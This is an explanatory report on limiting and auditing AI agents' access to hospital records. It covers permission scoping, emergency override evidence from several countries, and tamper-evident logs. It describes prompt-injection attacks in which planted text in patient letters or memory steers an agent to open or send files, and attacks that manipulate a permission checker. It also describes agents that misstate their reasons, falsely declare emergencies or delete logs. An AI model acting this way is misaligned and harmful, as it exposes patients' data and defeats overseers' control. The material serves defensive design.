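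The researchers also let the same model give the verdict directly, without the five questions. On a smaller sample, the Qwen agent completed 12.75% of tasks with direct verdicts and 29.25% with MetaPermit. Attack success was low in both cases, at 0.25% with direct verdicts and zero with MetaPermit, so the fixed rules mainly helped the agent complete more tasks.

They improved consistency less. Ma and colleagues ran 50 decisions through each system 20 times. MetaPermit gave the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of them, against 32% for the direct verdict. Its verdicts on the rest varied because the model's answers to the five questions varied. An auditor can see which rule applied but can't assume that the same request would get the same verdict again.

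To test whether an attacker could manipulate MetaPermit, the researchers gave it 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed its rules and told the model which answers to give. The text changed the model's answer about risk in 16.8% of calls, but MetaPermit still blocked all 95 because of the model's other answers. This is encouraging, but with no successes in 95 attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 4%, and an agent can make many attempts quickly.

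*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses a small language model to read the task description before the agent starts and predict which of 15 permissions the agent will need. The agent gets the predicted permissions that its department's role also allows. Noyan argues that organizations settled for roles because nobody could set permissions for each task a human employee does, but an agent's tasks arrive as text that software can read.

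Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested it on 100 more. Compared with giving the agent every permission, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, with each permission weighted by its risk, and role and task limits together removed 84.4%. But 21 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes the exposure removed by wrongly withholding those permissions. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be needed (a precision of 0.90). No setting of this model met that standard, and neither did a larger commercial model.

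For confidential data, granting too much access is the more serious error. Permission to read the database made up a quarter of unneeded grants, more than any other permission. Noyan also concedes that the model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description. If a hospital pasted a patient's letter into that description, the letter's writer could influence the agent's permissions.

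### When nobody knows what the task will need

Those 21 tasks illustrate the main objection to narrow tiers. An agent that keeps stopping for lack of a permission frustrates staff, so they set its tier too wide. In the pattern Microsoft describes, a team first gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. When the agent later has to fix the problems it finds, the team adds write access, usually more than the job requires, and never revisits the decision.

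*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities in its customers' cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. The paper's own example is a coding assistant that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the next task may be to repair the code, which requires write access.

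They reply that access can start small and grow. An agent begins each session with a small baseline. It can ask for more within an outer limit, the envelope, that its owner set beforehand. Each addition is a lease that runs out, and it draws on a budget that refills over time. The price depends on the power of the permission, for which they suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier then raises the price as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

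s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The main example of such a combination is input from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or make changes. When the billing agent reads the patient's letter, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. When it opens her invoices, φ rises to 2/3 and the multiplier to 3. Emailing her a reply would complete the combination, so the system refuses, however much of the budget is left. Giving up access to the invoices doesn't change this, because the agent has already read them.

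This refusal is drastic for an agent whose job is to answer complaints, since the hospital would have to let the clerk send the reply. But it would also stop a hijacked agent from emailing a patient's file to whoever planted the instruction.

When it plans, the agent sees how much of the budget each tool would use, in the hope that it will choose the tool that uses less. It is not yet known whether it would. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Because the prospect of an audit does not deter the agent, a separate program has to enforce the budget. Nobody has yet tested the scheme as a whole.

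Silverlock disagrees about when access should grow. In his model, a running task can only lose permissions. If a template proves too narrow, the system collects evidence and proposes a change to the person in charge. An approved change applies to later tasks. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so repeated refusals alone are a poor reason to widen a template.

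The disagreement is about how much an organization would lose to a hijacked agent. Under a leasing scheme, such an agent can request everything in its envelope, one lease at a time, until it uses up its budget or reaches a forbidden combination. The hospital should therefore treat the envelope, not the baseline, as the agent's real tier. Leases make sense for something like an extra insurer's letter in the same patient's file, but for psychiatric notes it would be safer to end the task and make somebody start a new one.

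### Guidance from standards bodies

NIST's August post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. According to the post, much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, can give the agent an identity, and OAuth can give it limited access on someone's behalf. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, so a program could request access to one patient's invoices instead of "billing". Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the original authorization down a chain of agents and help ensure that each receives less authority than the one before.

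More guidance on the separate parts is becoming available. The Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and in October it followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and the question remains open. Microsoft's answer is to keep the identity stable, so that the organization can manage and retire it, and to make only the permissions temporary. That seems right for the billing agent, since an auditor will want to compare what it did in March with what it did in June.

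NIST's larger project is at an early stage. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST plans to try out commercially available products in the laboratories of its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and publish a practical guide. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the comments received. The center is inviting more comments and still seeking advice on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the best way to address the problem.

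## Does emergency override access work in hospitals, and should agents have it?

However carefully an organization sets its access tiers, someone will eventually need a record their tier doesn't cover. Hospitals rely on break-glass access for such cases. The name comes from the glass that people break to pull a fire alarm, according to *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*.

### Why hospitals allow first and ask later

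When in doubt, hospital record systems grant access, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as those for railway signals or nuclear plants, deny it, as Hystad (2014) points out in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Hospitals have good reason to grant it, because mistakenly blocking a legitimate request can worsen a patient's condition and even cause a death, as Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. Hospitals also cannot foresee every legitimate request. Care is often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules, as Røstad (2009) argues in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*.

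A rough inequality expresses the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a request is proper. A hospital that cannot tell whether it is should allow the request when

p × R > (1 − p) × W

where R is the harm of refusing a proper request and W is the harm of allowing an improper one. When an emergency doctor is treating an unconscious patient, p is close to 1 and R may be a death, so the hospital should let her in. When a billing clerk wants the same file, R is a refund that arrives a few days late.

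When the doctor tries to open the patient's psychiatric notes, a window warns her that they are restricted and that the system will record what she does. She gives a reason, in many systems retypes her password, and gets in without waiting for anyone's permission. Some systems open only part of the record, require another override to see more, and end her access after a set time. The access log marks her entry as an override. Depending on local rules, the hospital then tells the patient, and somebody checks whether there was an emergency. Guidance for the Norwegian health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, requires a documented justification and treats every use as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that the hospital has to follow up.

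Software handles every step up to the log entry. A person with enough time must then do the review, and the evidence from Norway and Australia suggests that emergency override usually fails at this step.

### Norway's two overrides

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and staff had either picked reasons from a preset list or typed something uninformative.

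Hystad gives figures from Røstad's thesis, which cover eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. The hospitals had an emergency override and a general override, which was for ordinary, lawful work that the access rules didn't provide for. Staff used the general override for 17% of all record openings, and the emergency override 67 times.

Hystad also puts the general override at 54,096 uses and the emergency one at 0.07% of openings, but the figures are inconsistent, since the first implies about 318,000 openings in the month and the second about 96,000. The 54,096 may be a count of patients instead of uses. The contrast between the two overrides is too large for this to matter much, and Hystad found it again in newer data from a hospital trust in southern Norway. Over two months in 2013, staff there used the general override 33,397 times and the emergency override 180 times. Many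 of the reasons they chose involved passing information to another clinician or a public body, or answering a patient or relative.

The emergency override stayed rare, at about three uses a day in the southern trust, few enough for one reviewer to check. The general override had become a normal way to open a record, and reviewing every use would have been a large job. Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts and found that they did not systematically control or follow up employees' access to patient records.

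### The unnecessary override in Australia

My Health Record is Australia's national online summary of patients' health information. Patients can set a code that restricts who sees their record, and health workers can override the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) reports 80 uses of the override in July 2018 and 205 in March 2019. Only 8.2% of the uses were on records with any restriction to override.

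Some press reports wrongly treated the rest as misuse. If a record has no restriction, a health worker who is treating the patient can open it normally, so pressing the emergency button gives her no extra access. The auditors took the figure as a sign that staff needed more training. The figure also looks worse than it is, because patients had set an access code on only 0.1% of records, so staff were using the override on restricted records far more often than if they had pressed the button at random.

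The auditors were more critical of the follow-up. The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every use. Some providers never replied, so the agency couldn't establish whether those uses were proper. Some of the replies it did receive pointed to a possible breach of the law, but neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies, all chosen because the system's logs showed they had used the override in 2022. *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024) reports that 65% of those who answered the question said their organization had not used it that year, and only one in six gave the right number of uses.

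Fewer than 13% of the organizations reviewed their access logs, and more than half of those had no schedule for doing so. About 28% said they recorded each use, but all except one of these had missed some. Even among the 89 organizations with a written policy on keeping such records, almost half kept none.

Most of these organizations were small, with seven or fewer people who had access to the system, and a hospital with a privacy office should do better. Still, the people responsible for the access mostly didn't know what was in the central log, even though it was complete. Sixteen organizations had noticed possible misuse. The law required all of them to tell the agency, but only six did.

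### What a stated reason is worth

Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic reports. At São João hospital in Porto, anyone else who tried to open one after May 2009 got a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) reports 5,608 such attempts up to the end of 2012, and in 45% of them the user gave up after the warning. This is decent evidence that a warning puts people off, although some who gave up may have been doctors with a proper need.

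The users who continued mostly chose a stock reason. In 40% of cases they claimed urgency, and in 27% they claimed that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group. Among the three heaviest users, one claimed to belong all 131 times and another claimed urgency 134 times out of 137. The list of authorized staff may have been out of date, or these users may have found the quickest way through the window, but the reasons alone aren't enough to tell which.

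The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires tried something similar with its whole record system. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analyzed 20.5 million record openings over a year. Rules about who was treating whom covered 85% of these. For the other 15%, more than 8,000 a day, staff were asked for a reason in a pop-up window. Of the reasons staff typed, 52% were nonsense or abbreviations with no clear meaning. Over the year, staff typed less and more often chose "patient under my care", which took two clicks. Alassia and colleagues suspect that staff had grown used to the window, as they do to other alerts. The researchers also had no way to tell whether the reasons staff chose were true.

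The legible reasons were still useful because they showed that nutritionists and staff handling referrals or billing needed records that the rules had not allowed for. Billing alone accounted for about 125,000 entries. The hospital added these needs to its rules. Røstad and Edsberg likewise found that the informative reasons in their log were a good starting point for redesigning access. Stated reasons can help an organization find badly drawn tiers, but they are weak evidence about the people who typed them.

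The American Medical Association (AMA) makes a related case against putting the override on too many records. Some American health systems require it for the records of all employees and their families, to protect them from curious colleagues. The AMA says in *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* that federal privacy law doesn't require this and that the extra steps take time away from patients. It would let employees request the protection instead. The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in fewer steps, but the Buenos Aires figures suggest that limiting the override is also better for privacy. Staff who have to justify thousands of routine openings learn to click through the window, and they will probably do the same when the record is sensitive.

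### What changes when an agent breaks the glass

The hospital override is easy to use and relies on people to use it sparingly. Because an agent has no job to lose, it may not use the override sparingly.

Requiring a reason wouldn't restrain the billing agent. Staff in Buenos Aires typed nonsense, probably because they were in a hurry, but the agent would write a fluent sentence with the right complaint number every time, whether or not that was the real reason. Its log would look much better than Porto's but would be harder to audit, because a user who gives the same reason 131 times is easy to spot.

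The agent is also fast. Health workers across Australia used the My Health Record override 6,557 times in 2022. An agent that opened one record every two seconds would open 6,557 records in under four hours.

A hospital that wants its agents to have an emergency override could adapt it by requiring a second person's approval, capping the number of uses, making the access expire, or notifying the patient, each of which protects against a different risk.

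If a person has to approve each emergency override beforehand, the agent can work no faster than the approver. The request should show the open complaint and the patient's name, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. The approver should not be the clerk who set the task, because she wants it finished and may be using the agent to look up a neighbour.

The number of requests matters more than who approves them. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and a proper check takes five minutes. If 1% of complaints need an override, the approver spends 50 minutes a day on checks. If 15% do, the share of openings that needed a reason in Buenos Aires, the checks take twelve and a half hours. No single approver can do that in a working day, so they would approve most requests without a proper check. Telling the approver to be careful won't fix this approval fatigue.

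To detect approval fatigue, a hospital needs to know what share of improper requests its approvers refuse. The overall approval rate isn't enough, because if 10 of 1,000 requests are improper, a perfect approver grants 99% of all requests and one who never reads them grants 100%. The hospital could send approvers a few test requests that it knows to be improper and count how many they refuse.

The evidence from Porto and Buenos Aires is discouraging here. Those users were answering prompts about their own access, and their hospital could blame them personally for it. Someone who approves an agent's request has less at stake and may know less about the case, so that person is unlikely to read prompts more carefully than the hospital users did.

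Ordinary software can enforce **a cap** on how often an agent uses the override, whatever reasons the agent gives. With a cap of c records a day and a review every d days, a hijacked or misaligned agent can open at most c × d restricted records between reviews. For example, a cap of five a day with a weekly review limits it to 35. Without a cap, an agent opening one record every two seconds could open about 300,000 in the same week. The Norwegian figures suggest that a low cap would seldom get in the way of real emergencies, since eight hospitals together had only 67 in a month.

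The cap has to cover every sub-agent that works on the agent's behalf, or the agent could multiply its allowance by delegating. The cap also doesn't protect a patient whose file is the only one the agent opens.

In the record system that Hystad studied, the general override lasted one day by default, and some users wanted it to last longer. A short limit matters for people, who may leave a record open or return to it out of curiosity. An agent can read the whole file in the first second, so for agents, limiting how much each override opens matters more than limiting how long it lasts. The hospital could open one part of a record at a time, as some systems already do, and count each part towards the cap.

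Telling patients who opened their records can help catch misuse, because patients often know things the privacy office doesn't, such as whether they were in hospital that day. In New York, a provider that breaks the glass on a regional health information exchange must tell the patient within ten days and explain how to request the audit log, according to HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions*. Denmark sends patients a letter when a general practitioner or specialist who isn't treating them opens their record, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*. The Danish system works out who is treating whom from admissions, payments to practitioners and referrals, so it doesn't rely on the doctor's explanation. Australian patients can turn on text or email alerts for when someone uses the emergency override.

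The Danish approach suits agents best. The system compares each access with records that the agent didn't write and sends the patient a letter only when the two don't match, so patients are less likely to ignore the letters. The hospital must keep the agent away from these letters, though, because the billing agent answers patients' mail. Otherwise, a patient who writes back to ask why someone opened her psychiatric notes might get her answer from the agent that opened them. The letters also come too late to prevent the breach, and a patient can't always judge whether the billing office had a good reason to open her records.

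### Who should break the glass

The billing agent shouldn't have an override. For an emergency doctor, the harm from delay outweighs the risk of improper access, but a refund can wait until Monday without endangering anyone. When the agent reaches a restricted file, it should stop and pass the complaint to a staff member entitled to read the file. HealtheConnections applies a similar test to organizations, denying break-glass access to those that don't routinely manage medical emergencies.

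An agent in an emergency department is a harder case because delay could harm the patient. Suppose it is compiling a list of an unconscious patient's drugs and finds that the psychiatric notes are restricted. A doctor is normally at hand who can break the glass herself and let the agent read the drug list for that one patient. New York's rules already allow a similar arrangement between people, in which a nurse may break the glass under the immediate direction of a licensed practitioner and must record who authorized it. If the agent works the same way, the decision stays with someone who can see the patient and whom the hospital can question afterwards.

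That leaves emergencies in which no person can respond in time, such as a failure at night that an agent could repair if it had a restricted password. For these, an organization might reasonably allow a single automatic override that opens one named resource and pages the on-call engineer. The organization should define such emergencies beforehand and have a monitoring system confirm that one is happening, since an agent could otherwise declare an emergency to get the password.

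The main objection to refusing agents an override is that staff will find a worse way around the restriction. They might give the agent a wider tier in advance or let it use their own login, and neither would leave the conspicuous log entry that an override does. This worry is realistic, because in two of the four Norwegian hospital trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined, employees had lent each other their user names and passwords. A hospital that refuses its agents an override therefore needs somebody to pick up the blocked complaints promptly, so that clerks don't start lending the agent their passwords.

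## What must an access log record, and who should keep it?

In the early 1990s a nurse at a public hospital in Finland, who was also a patient there, began to suspect that her colleagues knew she was HIV-positive. Until mid-1992, all staff could open the patient register. In 1996 she asked the regional authority who had read her file, but the hospital could not tell. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *I v. Finland* (2008), the hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations of each file, listed them by working unit instead of by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive.

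The Finnish courts rejected her claim for damages because she could not prove that anyone had opened the file unlawfully, although the appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' remarks. The European Court held that Finland had violated her right to private life. It reasoned that the burden of proof was unfair because a log of everyone who opened the file, or tighter access to it, would have put her in a better position.

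A hospital whose agents all share one account is in much the same position, since its log records only the account and not which agent used it.

### One complete entry

Virtually all American health-record systems log at least who opened a record, whose record it was, when it was opened, and what the user did, according to *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* by Rule, Chiang and Hribar. HL7's standard for break-glass access, *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), adds the organization, the system, the network address and the reason.

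Four fields can be enough when the user is a nurse, because the privacy office can ask her about the rest. An agent's answers are less reliable, so the log has to record what the office would otherwise learn by asking. The table shows a full entry for the billing agent, next to what the log might show if the agent used a shared account.

| Field | Separate agent identity | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
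| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Billing agent 2 | "billing-service" |
| Model | Model version 5.1, instructions version 14 | Not recorded |
| Acting for | Clerk 4471 | Not recorded |
| Task | Complaint 2093, template "duplicate charge" | Not recorded |
| Sub-agent | Invoice reader, started by billing agent 2, may read invoices only | Not recorded |
| Exact query | `SELECT invoice_no, date, amount FROM invoices WHERE patient = 58213 AND month = '2026-03'` | Read from invoice table |
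| Records returned | Invoices 88120 and 88164 | Not recorded |
| Rule that allowed it | Invoices of the patient named in the complaint | Not recorded |
| Outcome | Allowed | Allowed |

The privacy office learns from the right-hand column that some program on the account read the invoice table. The office can't compare the patient with the complaint because the entry contains neither, and the entry would look the same if the agent had read the invoices of 300 patients.

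The log should record the model version because a supplier can replace the model while the agent keeps its name. If one version is found to follow instructions planted in letters, the hospital will need to find everything that version read. The log should include the returned records as well as the query, since the same query may return different rows a month later. It should also record the access rule, which helps to assign blame. If the template allowed too much, whoever wrote it should fix it.

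In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose recording the task and permissions that an agent passes to each sub-agent, so that software can check that the sub-agent never gets more permissions than its parent had. They also propose counting how often an agent uses each approval. Otherwise, an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash can use an approval several times, even if the approver meant to let it open one file once.

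The log should also record refused requests. HL7's standard requires an entry when an override succeeds, but a burst of refusals, such as 200 in a minute, may be the first sign that somebody has hijacked the agent.

### Who writes the entry

The agent should not write its own log. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design, ordinary code writes each record and stores it where the agent can't change it. They call this code the harness. In the hospital, the harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls.

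But the harness records only what passes through it, and Shah and Kathrotia concede that an attacker can still steer an agent onto an unlogged route. The database, or a gateway that handles every request to it, should therefore keep a log as well. This log would contain less than the harness log, because the database or gateway receives a credential and a query but not the letter the agent has just read. If both logs include the same request number, software can match their entries, and a database read with no matching entry in the harness log needs an explanation. The Australian override records also support logging at the source, since the central log was complete while most clinics' own records had gaps.

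An outsider can try to corrupt the log through the material an agent reads. For example, a patient's letter might contain a line attributing it to the finance department. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to identify the source from the tool call that fetched the text and ignore any claim in the text about its origin.

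The log entry can still include the agent's stated reason, labelled as the agent's statement so that the privacy office doesn't confuse it with the complaint number, which came from another system.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file, and so can an agent with enough permissions, like the one that deleted the firewall logs. Tamper-evident logging lets other people detect such changes.

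It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number, the hash. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the logger computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

Here X<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, C<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far.

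A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. The chain starts from zero, and each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number of the record the agent opened, and dividing by 997. In this example, the agent opens records 212, 845 (a set of psychiatric notes) and 367. Somebody later changes 845 in the log to 215, an ordinary invoice.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recomputed hash |
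|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| 2 | 845 | 438 | 215 | 805 |
| 3 | 367 | 984 | 367 | 397 |

If the culprit changes only the record number, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 438. If the culprit also recomputes the hashes, the log is consistent again but ends in 397. The privacy office will notice, provided it wrote down 984 beforehand and kept it somewhere the culprit couldn't reach. Without that outside copy, the chain proves nothing. (The toy function is also far too weak for real use, because changing 845 to 1842 would leave every hash as it was.)

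Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that keeps its own log and only occasionally contacts a trusted machine. The two machines share a secret starting key. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute a seal on the latest hash in the log's hash chain. It then hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest key and cannot work backwards to the earlier ones, so the intruder can't forge seals for old entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive the others and check the seals when it receives the log.

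Schneier and Kelsey note that this is worth doing only if the machine lacks a reliable connection to the trusted one. A hospital network normally has such a connection, so the hospital can send every entry to a second machine as soon as it is written. But then the hospital has to trust whoever runs the second machine.

### A tree with short proofs

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, do not trust the logger at all, so it must prove to auditors that it has not tampered with the log. If the log is a hash chain, showing that an old entry is still in place requires a hash for every entry after it. In a log of 80 million entries, a proof for a randomly chosen one might take 800 megabytes.

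They arrange the hashes in a tree instead. With four entries, the logger hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results into a single number, the root, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the logger supplies the entry, the hash of the fourth entry, and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. Doubling the size of the log adds only one level to the tree, so 80 million entries need about 27 levels. The prototype's proofs came to about 3 kilobytes.

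A dishonest logger might keep two versions of the log, one for the privacy office and one for the regulator, each with a valid root. Crosby and Wallach therefore require a second kind of proof, which shows that today's root covers everything yesterday's did, unchanged. Auditors also have to exchange the roots they receive, or they would not discover that there are two versions.

A reviewer can also use the tree to verify that a list is complete. Suppose the program that submits entries to the logger flags every break-glass entry, and the logger marks each branch of the tree that contains one. The flags go into the hashes, so the logger can't remove one unnoticed. A reviewer who asks for all break-glass entries from March can then check that the logger left none out, without reading the millions of routine entries. This works only if the submitting program flags entries correctly.

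Hospitals should be able to afford this. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

### What an intact log can't prove

Tamper-evident logging protects an entry only after the logger has received it. If the agent reads a file by a route that nobody logs, the log will have no entry for that read, and every proof will still succeed. A hash chain also can't show whether the reason recorded for an access is true. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who controls the logging machine decides what it writes from then on, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer.

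Somebody also has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that if whoever runs the log knows nobody will audit a particular root, they can tamper with the entries under it without risk.

These limits matter most with a misaligned agent, which may not need to tamper with the log. It could obtain data that serves its goals while working on a real complaint under a valid template, and the log would accurately record a proper access.

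### Agents that work for days

Some failures begin long before the access that reveals them. Suppose the billing agent reads a letter on Monday that contains a planted instruction, and saves a note about it to memory. On Thursday, while working on another complaint, it retrieves the note and opens a file it has no reason to open. Thursday's log entry correctly records the agent, the clerk and the query, but doesn't link the access to Monday's letter.

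Shah and Kathrotia propose giving each piece of text an identifier and recording each time it moves, for instance from a letter into memory or from memory into a new session. An investigator could then trace Thursday's query back to the letter. The harness would also log what happens when the agent's working text grows too long and software replaces it with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's restrictions. If the clerk told the agent to stay out of psychiatric notes, the log should show whether that instruction was still in its working text when the agent opened them.

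Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a reused approval or a restriction lost in a summary. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from the full records, with no false alarms in either case. Without the links between pieces of text, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so the detection rate would probably be lower for faults they hadn't thought of. The comparison is still informative because many organizations would think of keeping a tool-call log.

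Access logs need little storage space. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a billing agent that produces 50,000 a day would add about 26 megabytes daily, plus the full texts they refer to.

### What the law requires

The US HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR) requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data, and to give every user a unique name or number. It does not list what a log entry must contain. Because the rule requires hospitals to examine activity as well as record it, a hospital can face a penalty for keeping a log it never reads.

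The government proposed extensive changes to the rule in January 2025, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date for final action has slipped by more than a year. Another proposal would loosen regulation by removing "auditable events and tamper-resistance" from the criteria for certifying health-record software, according to the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. HIPAA would still require hospitals to keep logs, but certification would no longer assure them that the software they buy protects those logs.

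The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space requires health-record systems to include a logging component that records at least the healthcare provider, the specific person who accessed the data, the categories of data, the time and the data's origin. Patients will have the right to see, free of charge, who accessed which of their data and when, for at least three years after each access. These duties start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for scans, test results and discharge reports.

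The regulation's minimum fits agents poorly. The person in the log has to be a "natural person", which an agent isn't, so a hospital could presumably comply by naming the clerk without mentioning that an agent read the data. The minimum also doesn't require the log to include the query, the reason or the rule. The patient's right covers access through a service for health professionals in the course of healthcare, so it may not extend to access by a billing office.

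If the maker of a high-risk AI system claims that it works with the logging component, the regulation requires the maker to prove that the system meets the same requirements. The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but an agent that checks for double charges probably isn't high-risk.

The new standard may benefit European patients before 2029. Cuatrecasas' *Traceability of access to health data* describes a decision in which Spain's data protection authority used it to interpret patients' existing right of access.

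A hospital that keeps a good log must still prevent unauthorised access. In the Finnish case, the European Court of Human Rights held that the chance to claim compensation afterwards was not enough, and that the nurse was entitled to "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access".

### The log contains secrets too

A log entry showing that the billing agent opened a patient's psychiatric notes reveals that the patient has such notes. In the Finnish hospital, an entry linking the nurse to the infectious diseases clinic would have revealed to a colleague most of what the nurse wanted to hide. Agent logs can reveal even more, because exact queries and transcripts may contain names and diagnoses. The billing agent should have no access to its own log, because it could also learn from it which requests the hospital refuses.

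Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, since anyone could hash every possible patient number and look for a match. They would keep the full texts in a separate store that is encrypted or open to few people.

Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted text, so an auditor can check that the log is intact without being able to read it. The trusted machine releases keys only for the kinds of entry the auditor may see, so someone can review overrides without seeing entries about invoices. Schneier and Kelsey expect these auditors to keep their own logs, which someone else audits.

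How long to keep entries is harder to settle. Shah and Kathrotia want the original text kept as long as any memory derived from it exists, which could conflict with a promise to delete a patient's data. Crosby and Wallach's tree at least lets a logger delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

When a hospital hires an outside company to check an AI agent's actions, the company gets another copy of the hospital's secrets. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the company to check a tool call before it runs without seeing its contents. The hospital's software converts the task, the call and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The encryption allows arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, so the company can compare the list with examples of unsafe calls without decrypting it. The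 hospital decrypts the resulting scores and blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

On 1,252 tool calls, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it caught every unsafe call and raised no false alarms. Encryption changed none of the decisions the researchers compared, and each encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds in a typical configuration. The method assumes that the company may be curious about the data but will follow the agreed procedure. Because the company sees only encrypted numbers, it can't investigate why the agent wanted a particular file. The hospital would still need its own reviewer who can read the entries.

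## Does reviewing access logs catch or deter misuse?

In April 2018 the Haga hospital in The Hague reported that employees had pried into the file of a well-known Dutch patient. Its log identified 197 employees who had opened the file. The hospital concluded that 100 of them had no proper reason to do so, a number it later corrected to 85. These details come from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000.

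The fine was partly for weak logins and partly for failing to check access logs adequately. From January to October 2018, Haga checked the log of the famous patient's file on its own initiative and the logs of six others because patients or employees asked. Its policy was to check one file every two months, and it said it limited the number because the work is so laborious. An employee has to go through a file's log line by line and work out whether each person belonged to the patient's treatment team. Haga estimated that the first three steps of a check took about eight hours, a third to a half of the total. A full check would then take 16 to 24 hours, so a reviewer working 1,600 hours a year could check 67 to 100 files. By comparison, the hospital had 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017.

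The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held that random samples and checks after complaints were not enough at Haga hospital, because a random sample is not aimed at misuse. It approved of Haga's plan to check every emergency override weekly, but found six checks a year too few for files that staff had opened with their ordinary permissions. It also ordered the hospital to improve or face a further penalty of up to €300,000 (Riewald and Krens, 2019, *First Dutch GDPR fine for failing to ensure security of patient files*). The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that Haga then asked how many checks would be enough, since the law gives no number.

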